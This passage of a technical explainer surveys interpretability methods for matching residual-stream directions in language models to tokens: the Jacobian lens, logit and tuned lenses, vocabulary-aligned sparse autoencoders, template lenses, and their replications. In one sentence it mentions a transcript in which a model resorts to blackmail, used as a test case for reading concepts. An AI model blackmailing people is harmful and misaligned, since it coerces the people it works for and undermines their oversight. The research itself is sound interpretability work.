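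Σ⁻¹w can point in quite a different direction from the row w. If the rows have a variance of 25 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and w is (5, 1), then Σ⁻¹w is (0.2, 1), and the cosine between the two is 0.38. Real covariances are far more uneven. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) examined 17 models and found that the largest variance was between 2,600 and 284,000 times the smallest. An ordinary cosine test could therefore reject the vector that produces "Paris" most cleanly.

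So the row for "Paris" is the direction used to compute the token's score, but there is no general reason to expect the model to represent Paris along that same direction. Under the causal inner product the two directions are the same, which is its main attraction. The original theory covers contrasts such as male and female, though, and "Paris" has no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extends the theory to features without an opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. Several layers before the end, where the theory doesn't apply, the model might represent the city as the capital of France, or as the answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower, and only later turn this into a high score for the token.

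### A test across languages

Acharya and colleagues tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concepts between languages. They took a concept vector from one language, whitened it using the covariance Σ of that language's token rows, rotated it into a second language's space, and compared it with the second language's concept vector. If Σ captures something about meaning, whitening should improve the match.

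Whitening with the covariance matrix Σ made almost no difference. Across 68 combinations of models and language pairs, it beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time. Whitening with control matrices that had the same variances as Σ but random directions beat the rotation 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). Any benefit therefore came from evening out the variances, with no measurable contribution from the directions of Σ.

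This is a well-designed control, but it tests an application that Park and colleagues didn't propose. A rotation between languages could fail for many reasons even if the causal inner product were right within each language. Acharya and colleagues also computed the covariance slightly differently, using only one language's tokens at a time and not subtracting the average row.

A second finding in the paper is more favorable to the theory. Concept vectors computed from final-layer activations lay mostly in directions where the rows vary little, while differences between rows, such as "queen" minus "king", lay mostly where the rows vary a lot. This is roughly what s = Σ⁻¹r predicts, since multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance part of a vector and enlarges the rest.

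The pattern isn't entirely consistent. On one of the paper's two measures, the concept vectors of three of the 17 models aligned no more with the low-variance directions than random vectors did. Linear probes also aligned more with the low-variance directions in the two models where they worked, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. A probe scores activations, as a row does, so on this account it should have behaved like the differences between rows. The causal inner product remains a reasonable choice for the last layer, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the correct one.

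### Training features to match tokens

Another approach is to build the alignment in. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, trained sparse autoencoders whose features are rewarded for being close to a token. For each feature f_j, they found the token embedding with the highest cosine and added the average of these cosines to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} - \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_j \left( \max_i \cos(f_j, e_i) \right)$$

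Here e_i is the input embedding of token i, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The nearest token can change during training, and each feature is named after the token nearest to it at the end. Each autoencoder had as many features as the model's vocabulary has tokens, with at most 32 active at a time.

In GPT-2 Small, 89–94% of the features in layers 0 to 10 ended up with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with some token, as did 68.5% in layer 11, the last layer. In an ordinary SAE, the best cosines clustered around 0.1 to 0.2, about what random directions would give in a space of this size, and none reached 0.8. Ordinary SAE features in GPT-2 Small therefore generally have no token counterpart by the alignment criterion.

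The alignment barely affected reconstruction. Both kinds of SAE explained 96.5% of the variance in GPT-2 Small's activations and 93.1% in Llama-3.1-8B's. Forcing every feature to equal a token embedding exactly made reconstruction much worse. In GPT-2 Small, this version did worse than replacing every activation with the average activation, and in Llama it did about the same as that baseline.

The 89–94% figure may overstate how many of GPT-2's features could have been tokens, because it counts every feature in the dictionary, including any that are never active. The reconstruction term does not constrain a feature that never fires, so the other term can move it all the way to a token without increasing reconstruction error. With 50,257 features and at most 32 active at once, there may be many such features, and the minority with low cosines could account for much of the reconstruction.

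The paper's examples show that some aligned features are active and sensible. For a sentence about a café on Baker Street, the feature names include "located", "Street" and "corner". But the examples are a selection from the aligned features only, so they can't show how much of the activation these features explain.

Llama-3.1-8B gave weaker results. With a stronger pull, 92.8% of features aligned in the first layer, but alignment was lower in the middle and limited in the last layer. The anchors were input embeddings, which are also the rows of W_U in GPT-2 but not in Llama. The Llama experiment therefore doesn't test alignment with the unembedding. Using the rows of W_U as anchors might work better in late layers.

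The two SAEs also reconstruct the activations equally well with very different directions. At least some of those directions must therefore reflect the SAE's training, and one can't infer from a feature's name that the model uses that direction. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the name as a starting point and say that explaining a feature requires evidence about when it is active or what intervening on it changes.

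### Removing token rows from a steering vector

One such intervention tests whether a vector works because it promotes particular words. Suppose a steering vector v, whose top tokens are "sorry" and "cannot", makes a model refuse requests. The vector might represent refusal, or it might just push the model to start its reply with "sorry", after which a refusal is the natural continuation.

To separate these, stack the rows for the chosen words into a matrix R and subtract the part of v that lies in their span:

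$$v' = v - R^\top (R R^\top)^{-1} R v$$

The new vector v′ has a dot product of zero with each chosen row, so it no longer raises those words' logits by the direct path. If adding v′ still makes the model refuse, direct promotion of those words can't fully explain the refusal.

The choice of words matters a lot, because removing "sorry" leaves "apologies" and "unfortunately", as well as the same words in other languages. Removing every token would leave little of v, because the rows span almost the whole space. Removing only 20 rows from a random vector in GPT-2 Small would take away about 2.6% of its squared length (20/768), so it would be unsurprising if a steering vector survived. For a fair test, researchers should report how much of v they removed and compare the result with removing an equally large part at random.

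The choice of inner product also matters here. Subtracting multiples of Σ⁻¹w for each chosen word, instead of multiples of w, could also make the dot products with the chosen rows zero. The two versions of v′ would affect the other tokens differently, so it would be worth checking that the behavior persists with both.

A surviving behavior also doesn't show that the vector is unrelated to the words. If someone adds v′ in the middle of the network, later layers can respond by writing the row for "sorry" back into the stream. Acharya and colleagues provide some evidence that directions with little direct effect can still have large effects. They split concept vectors by how much the rows of W_U vary along each direction, then added the parts separately at four depths from the middle to the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the part in the 10% of directions with the highest variance raised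 perplexity by 383%, and the part in the lowest 10% raised it by 223%. In Mistral-7B, the low-variance part did more damage than the high-variance part. These figures measure only disruption, not whether the low-variance part also conveyed the intended concept.

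## Causal effect on the logits

The causal criterion defines the counterpart of a direction u as the token whose logit rises most when we add u to the residual stream, even if u doesn't resemble that token's row in W_U.

### Direct and total effects

Alignment measures only the direct effect of adding a direction, which reaches the logits without passing through later layers. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers' outputs. It is the difference in logits between an ordinary run of the model and a run with αu added at layer ℓ.

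The direct and total effects can differ greatly. Suppose u is at right angles to the row for "eight", but a feed-forward block at layer 30 responds to u by writing a vector that raises the logit of "eight" by 2. The direct effect on "eight" is then 0, and the total effect is 2.

For small additions, derivatives give the total effect without a second run. The Jacobian J of the final vector with respect to h_ℓ is a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes as coordinate j of h_ℓ changes. Leaving aside the final normalization, the change in the logits is

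$$\Delta z \approx \alpha \, W_U J u$$

The direct effect is one part of this. Each block adds its output to the stream, so at a single position the block's own Jacobian is I + B. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and B contains the derivatives of what the block adds. For two blocks,

$$J = (I + B_2)(I + B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2 B_1$$

The term I is the direct path, B₁ and B₂ are the paths through one block, and B₂B₁ is the path through both. At layer 10 of the largest GPT-2, 76 blocks remain, so the full product has 2⁷⁶ terms, only one of which is the direct effect.

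A direction can also affect the logits at later positions through attention, though it has no direct path to them. Neel Nanda gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up facts about Jordan at the position of his surname, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before anything in the text indicates that a sport will come next. "Basketball" is unlikely right after "Jordan" but likely after "of", so a test that measured only effects on the next token would miss the later effect.

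### Why one context can mislead

The effect of a direction on the logits depends on the text. In an invented example, a researcher takes a direction that represents spiders and adds it in ten contexts. It raises the logit of "8" by 3.0 in the one context that asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and has no effect on that logit in the other nine. It raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in all ten.

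Across all ten contexts, the direction raises "spider" by an average of 0.5 and "8" by an average of 0.3, so "spider" is the better candidate for the counterpart. A researcher who tested only the first context would instead conclude that the counterpart is "8". Averaging favors effects that recur across contexts over effects that depend on a particular question.

But a direction's average effect also depends on which contexts go into the average. If two of the ten had been questions about legs, "8" would have had the highest average, at 0.6. The collection of contexts therefore needs to be broad.

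### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues applies the same idea to a whole vocabulary at once. For a layer ℓ and a position t in some prompt, they compute the Jacobian of the final vector at t and at every later position t′ with respect to the activation at t. They then average over all these pairs of positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each from text that resembles pretraining data:

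$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right]$$

The result is one d × d matrix per layer. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, handles one coordinate of the output at a time, so each prompt takes d backward passes, or 4,096 for a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. The J-lens beat two older lenses with as few as ten prompts, so far fewer than 1,000 are enough. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default version of the lens stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

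To read an activation, the J-lens replaces all the remaining layers with this matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Without the normalization, the score of token i is w_i · (J_ℓ h), which equals (J_ℓᵀ w_i) · h. The vector in brackets is the J-lens vector for token i:

$$v_i = J_\ell^\top w_i$$

The J-lens vectors are the rows of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Adding v_i, the vector for token i, raises that token's logit more than adding any other vector of the same length would, on average and to a first approximation. Each layer has its own J_ℓ, so "spider" has a different J-lens vector at each layer. Using the vectors for a given layer avoids comparing a middle-layer direction with an unembedding row that only the end of the network uses.

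One way to apply the causal criterion to a direction u is to rank the tokens by v_i · u. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this and reports the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

The final normalization slightly complicates the effect on the logits. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) points out that the J-lens vectors, like the rows of W_U, have to include the multipliers γ where the model uses them. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the derivative of the normalization varies with the context, so averaging Jacobians of the residual stream isn't the same as averaging changes in the logits. The J-lens averages the Jacobians, while the spider example above averaged the changes in the logits.

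### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix turns the J-lens into the logit lens. In other words, the logit lens keeps the direct effect and drops everything that happens through later layers. The tuned lens keeps the idea of a separate map for each layer but gets the map by training:

| Lens | Vector passed to the final normalization | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
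| Logit lens | h | No map |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Training to match the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | Average of the model's derivatives |

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's final prediction, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This training objective is correlational, so it can favor information that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the activation at one position contains a "rain" direction that no later layer uses, while a copy at another position makes the model output "umbrella". Because the two copies occur together, a trained map can learn to predict "umbrella" from the unused one. The derivative of the model's output with respect to the unused copy is zero, so that copy would contribute nothing to the J-lens's output.

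Nanda describes the difference similarly. A regression from middle to final activations estimates what the model will probably represent at the end, including conclusions it has not yet reached. A derivative measures what the model would become more likely to output if the concept were very slightly stronger, and such a small change leaves little room for further reasoning.

The mathematical difference is less clear-cut than this suggests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear regression exactly:

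$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h) \, \text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here f(h) is the average final vector at this and later positions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The theorem also treats the output as a function of one activation alone, whereas the "umbrella" example depends on what other positions contain. So the causal interpretation of the J-lens still holds, but it may not explain the whole gap between the lenses.

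The tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in learning to predict only the next token, while the J-lens includes later ones. Nanda reads the ablations by Gurnee and colleagues as showing that most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens comes from future positions, since versions restricted to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens. Future positions mattered less in experiments by Yan and colleagues on the open model Qwen3-8B. They counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate concept among the lens's top ten tokens. The average was 18.7 for the full J-lens, 17.1 with only the effect on the same position, and 15.0 with only the effects on later positions.

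### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

The J-lens vectors come from averages, so a vector labeled "spider" may play no part in a particular computation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by intervening. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". At intermediate layers, the J-lens's top tokens included "spider", though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

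They then swapped "spider" for "ant". The two J-lens vectors form the columns of a matrix V, and the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each vector in the activation:

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function σ exchanges the two numbers in c. If the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 0.2 units of "ant", the swap subtracts 4.8 units of the "spider" vector and adds 4.8 units of the "ant" vector. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors may overlap, and a plain dot product would count the overlap twice. The swap doesn't change anything at right angles to both vectors. After a swap at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

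This is much more specific than showing that an intervention changes the output. A random disruption could have stopped the model from answering "8", but it would rarely have produced the correct answer for a different animal.

The researchers also tried the same procedure on 50 two-hop prompts, which require the model to infer one fact before it can retrieve another. They chose the replacement concept at random from the same category and counted a success if the matching answer became the top token. The procedure succeeded on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the J-lens vector often, but not always, carries enough of the concept to redirect the answer.

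A less interesting explanation for the successes would be that the "spider" vector overlaps with the "8" vector, so that replacing "spider" with "ant" also replaces a bit of "8" with a bit of "6". Nanda considers a subtler version, in which the vectors for "France" and "Paris" share a general "Frenchness" component. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model could then add "Frenchness" to "capital city" and get "Paris" without identifying the country as a separate step.

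If either explanation were right, swapping the intermediate concepts and swapping the answers should work at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps at different ranges of layers and found that the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This is good evidence that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

Another set of swaps tested whether one vector has the right effect in many contexts. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the ones for China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They failed mostly where the original activation had a low cosine with the J-lens vector of the source concept. Country names had the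 highest cosines and worked best, while number words had the lowest and worked poorly. J-lens vectors therefore vary in how well they match what the model uses to represent a token's concept, and some barely match it.

An intervention can also change the logit of a token other than the one on the vector's label. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens ranked "fight" near the top at the start of the second line. Swapping the "fight" vector for the "light" vector changed the next word from "coming" to "morning", so that the line ended in "morning light". Because the swap affected the logit of "morning" before the model reached the rhyming word, the immediate change in the logits alone would have suggested the wrong counterpart.

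### Which lens finds the intermediate steps?

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The concept was always a single token that was neither in the prompt nor the same as the output. They counted how often the concept appeared among each lens's top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for different values of k into one score.

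The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and word associations, but substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the activation where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would tend to output those tokens.

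For example, on a prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens readout moved from "color" through "Mars" to "red" over successive layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100). The tuned lens, which had learned to skip ahead to the answer, ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, though "Mars" still appeared at lower ranks in some layers.

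In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix A was close to the identity, and nearly all of its difference from the logit lens came from the constant b. Since b is the same for every text, the improvement in the lens's predictions there depended little on the activation. Adding such a constant can improve the average prediction score without revealing anything about what a direction represents.

On the two-hop prompts, removing the J-lens vector of an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. That result alone isn't very surprising, because the J-lens selects vectors for their effect on the output. The swap results are stronger evidence, because a swap succeeds only if the model gives a particular new answer, and J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often than the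 others across all three Claude models.

Removing the logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors still had about half the effect of removing the J-lens vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes usefulness for interventions as "largely absent" from these two lenses, which seems overstated.

The ranking reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to find intermediate concepts. That is reasonable, but it means that predictive accuracy can't be used to check whether a J-lens is working.

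### Replications and critiques

Nanda and two of his students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with a J-lens based on 25 prompts. They succeeded on multilingual prompts and typing errors. They also count associations as a success despite poor scores, because their dataset accepted only one answer and related words ranked highly. They failed to replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes in their experiments or a less capable model.

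In the most important result here, the two-hop test, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect on Qwen, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included closely related pairs such as France and Paris. That may be true, but the alternative explanation remains open for Qwen. The evidence that the swaps act on a separate intermediate step comes from Claude models, whose weights outside researchers cannot inspect.

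*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on the 34-layer open model Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gave "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. The J-lens gave "spiders" at layer 21, ranked it first at layers 22–24, and then gave "legs" and "claws". This follows the same pattern, though it is only one prompt.

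The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two on prompts where the open model Minerva-7B seemed to represent a token without outputting it. In the late-middle layers, the J-lens identified 25 such prompts and the logit lens identified 21. Interventions with the target token's direction produced 11 corrections, while controls with a random direction or an unrelated token's direction produced none.

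According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the logit lens already captures much of the structure that the J-lens finds, and that open models lack the clear division into bands of layers that the Anthropic study describes. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure and is very useful in practice. The J-lens is best seen as an improvement in the middle of the network, where the difference between a direction's total effect and its direct effect is most useful.

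*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, reports the most negative result. When scored by the rank of the model's own next token, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The Anthropic study found the same weakness and judged the lenses by whether they recovered intermediate concepts, so this result doesn't contradict it. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more worrying because its use of later positions might have helped there.

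The author's checks show that the details of the average can matter a lot. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens still did far better. Setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in J to zero made the J-lens score better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it then produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all generic filler. Common tokens can score well on a ranking test without carrying any information about the activation.

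### Opposite effects cancel

Averaging over contexts separates "spider" from "8", but it can also cancel out real effects. Suppose a direction represents "the opposite of what the speaker says". It raises the logit of "yes" by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half. Its average effect on "yes" is zero, even though it determines the answer in every context.

Averaging can also cancel a whole matrix. If the Jacobian in one context rotates a two-dimensional vector by 90 degrees and the Jacobian in another rotates it by −90 degrees, their average is the zero matrix, even though each Jacobian preserves the vector's length. Ostrow and colleagues stress that there is no reason to expect an average Jacobian to behave like the individual ones. In four open models, they found that the singular values of the average differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians.

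They also work out exactly which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1,

$$|J v| = a(v) \; \rho_\tau(v) \; \rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the direction's effect on the final vectors. The second, ρ_τ, is the fraction of that effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and the third, ρ_c, is the fraction of the remainder left after averaging over contexts. For example, if a direction has an effect of size 10, with ρ_τ = 0.5 and ρ_c = 0.1, the averaged effect has size 0.5. A direction with an effect of size 1 that never varies loses nothing to averaging, so it has twice the influence on the lens.

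This favors some kinds of content over others. The topic of a document can have a steady effect over many positions, but information about the type of the current word is soon out of date. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" changes how the model must use many other features, which makes their effects less consistent. The mathematical result holds for any model, but the experiments that vary these factors use a simple prediction task and a toy transformer, so it is an open question how much real language models lose this way.

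Several proposals do less averaging. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with weights that can be positive or negative. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses for picking out effects that oscillate from one position to the next. Yan and colleagues keep only the pairs of positions with the largest Jacobians. Using the top 20% of pairs raised their count of recovered concepts on Qwen3-8B from 18.7 to 22.1, but using the top 1% lowered it to 16.5. All of these methods add choices for the researcher, and a direction's top token may change with those choices.

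### Small changes and large ones

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and a large change can have a different effect. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), where x is the residual stream's component along the direction, and the neuron's output raises the logit of "king". At x = 0 the neuron is off and stays off if x increases slightly, so the derivative is zero. The Jacobian at that point would show no connection between the direction and "king", even though a realistic intervention, such as adding 3 to x, would make the output 2 and clearly raise the logit.

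Averaging over contexts helps because the neuron will already be on in some of them, but it can't correct for a neuron that is almost always off. The errors also build up when many layers remain. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the linear approximation's error was larger in early layers and fell towards the output, and they suggest this is why J-lens readouts are so poor near the beginning.

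Reading a whole activation h relies more heavily on the linear approximation. A derivative at h measures how adding a small vector to h changes the output. The J-lens instead multiplies J by h itself, as if the relation were linear all the way from zero, and has no constant term to correct for this. Scoring a direction u is closer to the derivative's meaning, since u represents a vector one might add to h.

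For these reasons, the lens is better at suggesting a token than at confirming one. Confirming a token requires adding or swapping the direction at a realistic strength, in contexts that weren't part of the average. Nanda expects the lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because an intervention also adds or removes any errors in the vector.

### An effect on a logit is not enough

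The model's output consists of logits, so almost any direction that affects the output changes some logit. Some token's logit must also rise the most relative to the others, just as some token must have the highest cosine similarity with the direction. If a causal effect on the logits were enough to give a direction a token counterpart, nearly every direction would have one.

The J-lens makes this problem easy to overlook because it normalizes J_ℓ h before scoring it. A vector with almost no average effect is scaled up to the usual size and produces a list of tokens that looks ordinary. This may happen often in the first third of the network, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens vectors are confined to a low-rank subspace, so many directions must have very little average effect on any token. A comparison with random directions should therefore use the unnormalized scores v_i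 · u and directions of the same length.

Even a large and consistent effect on the logits can suggest the wrong token counterpart. Suppose a direction represents a plural subject, and adding it where a verb is due raises "are", "were" and "have" relative to "is", "was" and "has". The effect could be far above the random baseline and consistent across thousands of contexts, so "are" might pass every test in this section. But the natural word for what the direction represents is "plural", and adding the direction might never make the model more likely to say that word.

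## Concepts with several tokens and tokens with several concepts

The Claude models' tokenizer splits "photosynthesis" into pieces, so the word has no row of its own in their unembedding matrix. The tests for alignment and causal effect both score one token at a time, so a direction that represents photosynthesis could at best match a fragment such as "phot". It would be odd to conclude from this that no word expresses what the direction represents, since "photosynthesis" does.

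### Which words get a token

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, using a vocabulary that developers fix before they train the model. A common method for building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding (BPE), starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. As a result, frequent words become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several. In an example from *Tokenizer*, a tutorial for Google's open model Gemma, the name "Derinkuyu" becomes "Der", "ink" and "uyu", while every other word in the sentence gets one token. The GPT-style tokenizer in the tutorial *Tokenization* splits "Binghamton" into "B", "ingham" and "ton" but keeps "University" whole. We can't infer from either split whether a model has a concept of the underground city or of the town in New York.

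Whether a word gets its own token depends on how the tokenizer was built as well as on how frequent the word is. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compares ways of building tokenizers and finds that one tends to keep "Photosynthesis" as a large token, while BPE more often splits such words. Two models trained on the same text could therefore differ in whether they have a token for photosynthesis if their tokenizers were built with different methods.

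A word fragment still carries some meaning. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, split tens of thousands of words from each of 41 languages with three generations of GPT tokenizers. Words that shared tokens were closer in meaning than chance or word length would predict. So a fragment like "phot" is a clue to a word's meaning, but it doesn't identify the word, because other words such as "photograph" share it.

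Splitting a word into several tokens could also affect what the model learns, since the model has to assemble a split word from its parts, while a single-token word has its own input vector. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested this on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and fed each one in as two tokens, so "airport" became "air" and "port". They derived a vector for each word from the activations at later positions, then looked for the closest match among the 500 words' J-lens vectors, the directions that most raise each token's logit on average.

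The closest match was the original word in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with 29–58% when using only the first fragment's vector and 23–67% when averaging the two fragments. The models evidently combine "air" and "port" into a vector much nearer to "airport" than to either piece. However, the closest of 500 candidates need not be identical to the original. The models were also trained on these words as single tokens, so they already had a representation to recover. The test can't show that words that are always split get equally good representations.

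### The template lens

Adding up the vectors of an expression's tokens gives a vector that ignores their order. Gong and colleagues point out that "black hole" and "hole black" have the same sum. Getting a vector by differentiating the probability of a whole word is also awkward when the word has several tokens, because the model has to produce the first token, such as "phot", before it can give a probability for the next one.

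Gurnee and colleagues get round this by starting from text. For each of about 12,700 common words, they asked Claude to write short passages for which that word would be the natural continuation. The passages vary in topic and style, never contain the word, and stop just before it would appear. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position, which gives a mean vector μ_w for word w at each layer. They then subtracted the overall mean μ and whitened the result:

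$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations over the same passages, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages share, such as being about to end in a noun. Whitening works as it does in the causal inner product, but uses the covariance of activations instead of token rows. The resulting vector t_w, the template, is the direction that best separates contexts where w comes next from contexts where it doesn't, according to linear discriminant analysis.

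The template involves no derivatives, so it is surprising that it should resemble a J-lens vector at all. The link is Stein's lemma, a close relative of the regression result of Yan and colleagues. For a Gaussian vector x and a differentiable function g,

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1} \, \mathbb{E}[g(x)(x - \mu)]$$

Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that w comes next. The left side is then the average effect of a small change in the activation on that probability, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. On the right, weighting each activation by the probability of w gives more weight to contexts that lead to w, so the expectation equals P(w)(μ_w − μ). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the template, apart from the constant P(w) and the λ term.

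The match is only approximate. The objections to the regression result, such as non-Gaussian activations, apply here too. The J-lens also differentiates the final vector rather than the probabilities, and it includes effects on later tokens, whereas the passages for a template all stop right before the word. Gurnee and colleagues offer the lemma as motivation and don't claim its assumptions hold.

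### How well templates work

On a prompt whose unstated intermediate step is photosynthesis, the template lens ranked "photosynthesis" first, while the J-lens's best result was "phot". On a transcript in which a model resorts to blackmail, the template lens gave "blackmail", while the J-lens gave "black" and "ext". A reader could probably have guessed "blackmail" from "black" and "ext", but only with the transcript at hand.

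Templates also work for interventions. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap on a Beethoven prompt changed "German" to "Russian". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" produced neither change.

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues used 126 multi-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, and counted how often each lens ranked the concept in its top ten. The J-lens did well on single tokens but got sharply worse as the concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. The pattern was the same for swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with single tokens and 59 with several.

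Neither lens is clearly better on single-token concepts. The template lens was slightly worse at reading and somewhat better at swapping on these prompts. These results reversed on the 50 two-hop prompts from the original J-lens evaluation. So the main obstacle for multi-token concepts seems to be the J-lens's vocabulary. If the model represented "photosynthesis" only as a sequence of pieces, a single vector for the whole word should have done worse.

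However, the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer in early layers. Even when its vocabulary included the word that the model went on to say, that word was in the lens's top ten at the last layer only 67% of the time. A few words ranked near the top on many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, and the researchers removed them from the list. The lens also needs a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

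Swapping templates may also change more than the intended concept. Passages that lead up to "Beethoven" are likely to involve Germany or Vienna, so the template averaged from them may carry some "German" along with the composer. The test of whether swapping the intermediate takes effect earlier than swapping the answer used J-lens vectors, so it doesn't settle whether templates have this problem.

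Gong and colleagues got much weaker results with templates on their five open models. On 2,400 prompts per model, the template lens had the intermediate concept in its top ten 21.7% of the time on average. Most of that shortfall comes from the fixed list, which contained only 25.7% of the targets even after they had enlarged it to 38,400 concepts. The lens found the large majority of the targets on the list. When they added the right concept to the candidates, the top-ten rate rose to between 67.5% and 80.8%, depending on the model.

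The swap results are more worrying. A swap counted as clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the old one dropped out. Template swaps were clean in 1.4–9.8% of trials, compared with 0.8–1.6% for random directions. This isn't a direct failure to replicate Anthropic's results, because the prompts, models and success measure all differ, but the evidence for the template lens's causal claims still comes mostly from one model family.

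The paper's own method, Concept Lens, doesn't use a fixed list of candidates. It takes high-ranking tokens from a lens such as the J-lens, has the model complete each one into a phrase with the original prompt in view, and then derives a vector for every candidate. For example, one prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. "Black" ranked eighth in the J-lens readout for Llama-3.1-8B, but "black hole" ranked first among the completed concepts. Starting from the J-lens, the method had the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts on average, and its clean-swap rates ranged from 15.7% to 59.0%. Given the correct first token and the prompt, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. Using the prompt this way helps find concepts, but it also means that the prompt supplies part of the answer. The separate scoring step ties that answer to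 the activation.

### Describing an activation in phrases

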